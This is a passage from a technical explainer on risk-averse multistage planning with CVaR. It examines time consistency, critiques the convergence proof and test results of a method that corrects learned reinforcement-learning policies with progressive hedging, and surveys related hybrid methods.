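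The loss can be much larger over longer horizons. With ten periods, it reached 28% with equal weights on the mean and the tail, and 68% with a weight of 0.8 on the tail. It was zero when all the weight was on either one. These returns are extreme, so the percentages are a poor guide to real portfolios, but the loss can be calculated the same way for any problem. The planner solves the remaining problem at each node and takes its first decision, then applies the original objective to the resulting final costs. This requires an optimisation at every node, so in a large tree the planner would have to sample paths.

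### Should plans be time consistent?

Rudloff and colleagues argue that they should, because the benefit of planning in stages comes from being able to adapt, and an adaptation the planner will refuse to make has no value. Their example supports this for any planner who re-solves the problem. They also quote Shapiro's earlier argument that a decision should not depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen. The gamble at A looks good only because the project might have reached B.

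However, the planner may care most about the total. A firm with a loan due in December needs to know the risk to the year's result, which total-cost CVaR measures. Rudloff and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners tend to choose the simpler objective because the recursive one has no direct interpretation. *Risk aversion*, a tutorial for the SDDP.jl software package, reports that production systems around the world use risk aversion over several stages.

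A planner can also avoid the reversal while still using total-cost CVaR, by keeping the original threshold y. As in the machine example, the objective with y fixed is an ordinary expected value, so it is time consistent. At A, with y = 10, the objective is 4 + 10 = 14 for the gamble and 5 + 10 = 15 for the fixed cost, so the planner keeps the original choice. The planner has to carry forward only the remaining budget, which is y minus the costs so far. Shapiro and Pichler object that this y still reflects outcomes that can no longer occur. This criticism seems fair when y is only a by-product of the scenario list, as in the project. It is weaker when y is close to a real limit, such as the December loan, which stays the same whatever the planner learns.

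They also describe how to change α at each node so that the original plan remains optimal. If ζ is the average scenario weight at a node, the new level is 1 − (1 − α)ζ. For the costs 12, 12, 0 and 0 above, the node where the cost is certain to be 12 has ζ = 2 and a new level of 0, while the shared node has ζ = 2/3 and a new level of 2/3. Shapiro and Pichler interpret the rule as accepting more risk after good news and less after bad. When outcomes are costs, their formula does the reverse, because α rises at the better node and falls at the worse one. Few planners would choose this rule for its own sake, so it is more useful for explaining the original plan than for guiding later decisions.

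Consistency therefore matters most when the planner will re-solve the problem and nothing enforces the original plan. Nested or expected conditional CVaR then gives a first decision that doesn't depend on later decisions the planner would abandon. If a contract, a fixed budget or an automatic rule will hold the planner to the original policy, total-cost CVaR is easier to explain, and minimising it gives a policy whose CVaR of total cost is no higher than under the other objectives. A planner who is unsure can simulate re-solving under both kinds of objective and compare the resulting costs. The later stages need checking too. In Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli's pension fund example, some policies with an attractive first allocation had a very high probability of needing extra money later.

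## Correcting a learned policy while it runs

A planner who re-solves the problem at every stage needs each answer before the next decision is due. Reinforcement learning does most of the computation in advance. It trains a computer program, by repeated trial in a real or simulated setting, to choose the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for any situation almost instantly. According to *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training uses only sampled experience, without the fully specified model that dynamic programming needs.

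A learned policy may break a limit on cash or capacity, even if training penalised it for doing so. *Neural-Progressive Hedging* (Ghosh, Lim and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the policy's action as a first proposal and uses progressive hedging to correct it before it is carried out.

### From proposal to action

Each time a decision is due, the method goes through four steps:

1. Observe the current state, sample a list of scenarios, and ask the learned policy for a plan.
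2. Start progressive hedging from that plan, with all multipliers at zero, CVaR as the objective and the hard constraints in every scenario problem.
3. After each round, set the common plan to κ × learned plan + (1 − κ) × average of the scenarios' answers, then update the multipliers.
4. When the run has settled, carry out the first action only, and start again at the next decision.

The blending parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the common plan is the learned plan, and at κ = 0 the method is ordinary progressive hedging. Ghosh and colleagues use two schedules for κ. A "warm start" sets κ to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The other sets κ to 1/(1 + i)² in round i, which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and switches to 0 after about 20 rounds.

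### Why the blending has to stop

If κ stayed above zero, the run could converge only to the learned plan. The multipliers stop changing only when every scenario's answer equals the common plan, and the average of the answers then equals it too. Because the common plan is a blend of that average and the learned plan, it can equal the average only if it also equals the learned plan.

Suppose a learned policy outputs 5 truckloads as the town's road salt order, when the best order is 8. With κ fixed at 0.5, the run can settle only at 5, with prices of −6 in a mild winter and 30 in a severe one. These prices average 12, so they act as a tax of 12 on every truckload, which makes an order of 5 look optimal. If the town also had to order at least 6, the run would never settle. The common order would approach 5.5, which is below that minimum, and the prices would grow without limit.

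Ghosh and colleagues prove convergence by noting that once κ is zero, every round is a round of progressive hedging. The proof has a gap, because the theorem of Rockafellar and Wets requires starting prices that average to zero, and the blended rounds produce prices that do not. With a warm start and r = 2, the town's first round gives answers of 3.5 and 8.75. The common order stays at 5, so the prices become −3 and 7.5, which average 2.25. Ordinary rounds never change that average, and the run converges to 7.44 truckloads instead of 8, at an expected cost of 24.63 instead of 24.

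The repair is to subtract the average from the prices when κ reaches zero, separately at each node if there are several stages. The multipliers u on the threshold need no repair, because the method does not blend the threshold.

With the repair, the learned plan affects only the starting point. In a convex problem with a single best plan, a good start reduces the number of rounds but cannot change the answer. In a nonconvex problem, it may lead to a better local solution.

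### The portfolio test

The first test used daily S&P 500 data. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy on prices from 2009 to 2016, tuned it on 2017 and 2018, and tested it on two periods of 30 working days in early 2019. They reported results for four selections of stocks, with each portfolio holding up to nine stocks and a cash account. At every step, the method sampled 1,000 scenarios from a lognormal model of price changes fitted to the training data.

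The table shows the results without any cash requirement, in per cent except for the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility:

| Method | Return, period 1 | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Return, period 2 | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 19.33 | 35.63 | 4.36 | 6.08 | 24.86 | 2.12 |
| Corrected policy, α = 0 | 22.47 | 40.29 | 4.44 | 7.44 | 29.10 | 2.22 |
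| Corrected policy, α = 0.95 | 22.47 | 40.29 | 4.44 | 7.44 | 29.10 | 2.22 |
| Corrected policy, α = 0.99 | 21.64 | 40.38 | 4.29 | 7.40 | 30.96 | 2.09 |
| Scenario program alone, α = 0 | 11.84 | 27.33 | 3.58 | 2.30 | 17.80 | 1.16 |
| Scenario program alone, α = 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| Equal shares, rebalanced | 12.08 | 17.16 | 5.68 | 1.38 | 12.50 | 0.97 |

Ghosh and colleagues label all these figures as annualised, but the returns must be totals for 30 days. A Sharpe ratio of 4.44 at a volatility of 40.29% implies a return of about 179% a year. A return of 22.47% every 30 working days is close to that, at about 189% a year without compounding. If 22.47% were the annual return, the Sharpe ratio would be only about 0.6.

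In the first period, the correction raised the return by 16% and volatility by 13%, so the return per unit of risk hardly changed. According to the paper, its method had higher Sharpe ratios than all the benchmarks, but in the first period holding equal shares did better.

Both test periods fall in the first quarter of 2019, when the index rose 13.07%, its best first quarter since 1998 (Bellucci, 2019, *S&P 500® Has Best First Quarter in over 20 Years*). A riskier portfolio would be expected to earn more in such a quarter, whether or not the method is any good.

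The results provide no evidence that CVaR produced the gains. The corrected policy performed identically at α = 0 and α = 0.95 in both periods. At α = 0.99 it earned slightly less, with slightly higher volatility. Thirty days contain only one or two of the worst 5% of days, and usually none of the worst 1%, so the test could not have shown much benefit in the tail.

The results for α = 0.99 are also doubtful. The scenario program alone put everything in cash, the cautious choice under its own model. The corrected policy had the same objective and should have converged to the same portfolio, yet its volatility was over 40%. The methods also disagreed at α = 0, where the scenario program returned 11.84% and the corrected policy 22.47%. Over a single period, a portfolio's return is linear in the amounts invested, so the starting plan should not matter. Leftover prices like the town's could explain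 the difference, as could stopping the runs early. In either case, the higher return came from staying close to the learned policy rather than from solving the CVaR problem.

The evidence on constraints is better. In a second version, the cash account had to cover payments that accumulated over time, averaging 2.5% of the starting investment per step. Two reinforcement learning methods designed for constraints failed to keep enough cash in the test, although one had learned to do so in training. The corrected policy met the requirement and still earned more than a simple rule that held back a fixed reserve. This fits the design, since the scenario problems impose the requirement when each decision is made.

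### The bike-sharing test

The second test used a simulator of Boston's Hubway system, with 760 bikes and 95 stations. Every half hour from 6 a.m. to noon, the operator decides how to distribute the bikes, within each station's limits. The objective penalises unmet demand and the work of moving bikes. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a demand model to two months of data, sampled 200 scenarios per decision and tested on three days.

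Compared with the learned policy alone, the correction raised the total reward by 11.3% with expected cost as the objective and by 7.9% with CVaR at 0.99. It also kept every station within its limits, which the two constrained learning methods did not. Results were best when κ started at 1/12 and decreased over the rounds. The learned policy may have helped here because the objective is nonconvex.

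Using CVaR therefore reduced the improvement in average reward. That could be worthwhile if it led to fewer very bad mornings, but three test days are too few to tell whether it did. Also, at a level of 0.99, only two of the 200 scenarios are in the tail.

### Conditions for using the method

The planner's actions must not influence the uncertainty. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop choosing how much inventory to order, where the only randomness is customer demand, which the order does not affect. When this condition holds, the planner can sample scenarios before choosing a plan and use the same scenarios for every plan. A small investor meets the condition, but a fund large enough to move prices does not.

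*RCSP* (2026), which applies CVaR to robot navigation, describes a loop in which the scenario model determines the robot's plan, the plan affects what the robot observes, and the observations determine which model fits best. The paper's guarantees on tail risk hold only under the assumed scenario model.

The planner also needs a usable model of the uncertainty and enough time to solve the scenario problems before acting. In a production-planning test in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* (Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2026), a learned policy chose an action in 0.16 milliseconds, while building and solving a large scenario tree took 6.4 seconds, about 40,000 times as long. A delay of several seconds is acceptable for a daily portfolio decision but too long for many kinds of machine control.

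### Learning which scenarios to keep

Recent work still combines the two approaches. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning as a complement to stochastic programming for large or urgent problems rather than a replacement. Unlike the method of Ghosh and colleagues, several newer methods use learning to prepare the scenarios and leave the decision to the optimiser.

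*Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) does this for a battery that buys and sells electricity. At each step, a learned policy sorts sampled price paths into a tree with at most six branches. A linear program then minimises expected cost plus weighted CVaR terms over the tree, and the battery carries out the first action. The resulting profit is the reward that trains the policy. The linear program enforces the battery's limits, so the battery stays within them even if a badly built tree leads to a loss.

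They trained the policy with 10 price paths per step and tested it on 200 simulated price histories:

| Method | Mean profit, 10 paths | Mean of worst tenth, 10 paths | Mean profit, 300 paths | Mean of worst tenth, 300 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 1,434 | 524 | 1,638 | 678 |
| Standard scenario reduction (backward) | 1,315 | 427 | 1,644 | 654 |
| Paths assigned at random | 1,301 | 382 | 1,624 | 653 |
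| Single average forecast | 1,235 | 278 | 1,615 | 585 |

With 10 paths, the learned tree nearly doubled profit in the worst tenth of cases compared with a single forecast. With 300 paths, random assignment gave most of the same improvement, so having several branches mattered more than choosing them well. These results are stronger evidence about the tail than 60 working days of share prices, but they don't isolate the effect of CVaR, because every method used the same objective. The simulated forecasts also came from the true price model, which a real operator would not have.

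Bruneel and colleagues minimise only expected cost, but they explain more precisely what a good tree should preserve. A node's regret is the extra cost of making all its price histories share one decision. They prove that, when the uncertainty affects costs but not constraints, the total loss from using a tree is exactly the probability-weighted sum of these regrets. Their method learns to estimate the regrets, then groups histories that can share a decision at little extra cost. For a battery, very different prices can share a node if waiting is the best action at all of them.

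Their trees gave better results than standard ones of the same size, even when the learned policy performed poorly on its own. This is an advantage over blending, where a poor policy makes the plan worse. In production planning, however, optimising over the tree beat the better of the two learned policies only when the tree was large enough. On real electricity prices, a lower predicted cost did not always lead to a higher reward, possibly because the price model was wrong.

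A learned model can also generate the scenarios. In *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025), the model generates possible returns, and a convex program with a CVaR term at the 0.95 level determines the portfolio.

### Other ways to combine them

A learned policy can make up for a short planning horizon. In *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026), the optimiser plans a few steps ahead and must finish near a state that the policy recommends. However, *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a poor recommendation can limit what the optimiser achieves. In *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025), the learned policy alone beat the policy and optimiser combined on one of two measures in simulations with uncertainty and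 a short horizon.

Learning can also speed up the solver. *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control* (Tran, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) splits a problem by scenario, much as progressive hedging does, and uses a learned approximation to speed up the step that minimises cost plus a quadratic penalty. The paper reports substantial speedups over two standard nonlinear solvers.

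*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) uses learned schedules for power plants as starting points for a solver. It also starts the solver from a simple rule, a control that Ghosh and colleagues' study lacked, to test whether the gains depend on a learned policy. The equivalent control for the portfolio would be to start progressive hedging from equal shares.

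Training can instead account for CVaR. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains policies under CVaR limits, and Wang and Cao (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise long-run CVaR in problems with finitely many states and actions. The resulting policies run without a scenario program, but nothing then checks each action against a hard limit. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a CVaR penalty from the reward in every period, and notes that this is not the same as controlling the CVaR of the total loss.

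*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses CVaR to correct a robot hand's actions as it moves, without a scenario program. A second learned model predicts a range of safety values for each proposed action, and a safety filter evaluates the action by the CVaR of that range instead of its mean. If the action fails, the filter searches for a passing action between it and a safe fallback. This resembles blending with κ, except that the filter chooses a new mixture for each action. α sets how readily the filter intervenes.
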